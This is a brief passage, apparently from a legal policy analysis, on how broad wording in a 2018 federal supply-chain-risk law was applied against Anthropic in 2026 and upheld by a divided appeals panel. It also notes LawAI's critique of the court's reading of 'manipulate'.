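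Broad wording can also cover cases lawmakers did not have in mind. A 2018 federal law lets agencies exclude suppliers that create a "supply chain risk", meaning a risk that someone will sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to LawAI, Congress was thinking of companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei, and of covert interference by foreign governments or other hostile actors.

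In March 2026 the Defense Department used this law against Anthropic, which had refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the decision. LawAI argues that under the majority's reading of "manipulate", nearly any deliberate design choice could count as manipulation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. A company challenging a shutdown order under H.R. 9917 would have to go to the same court.
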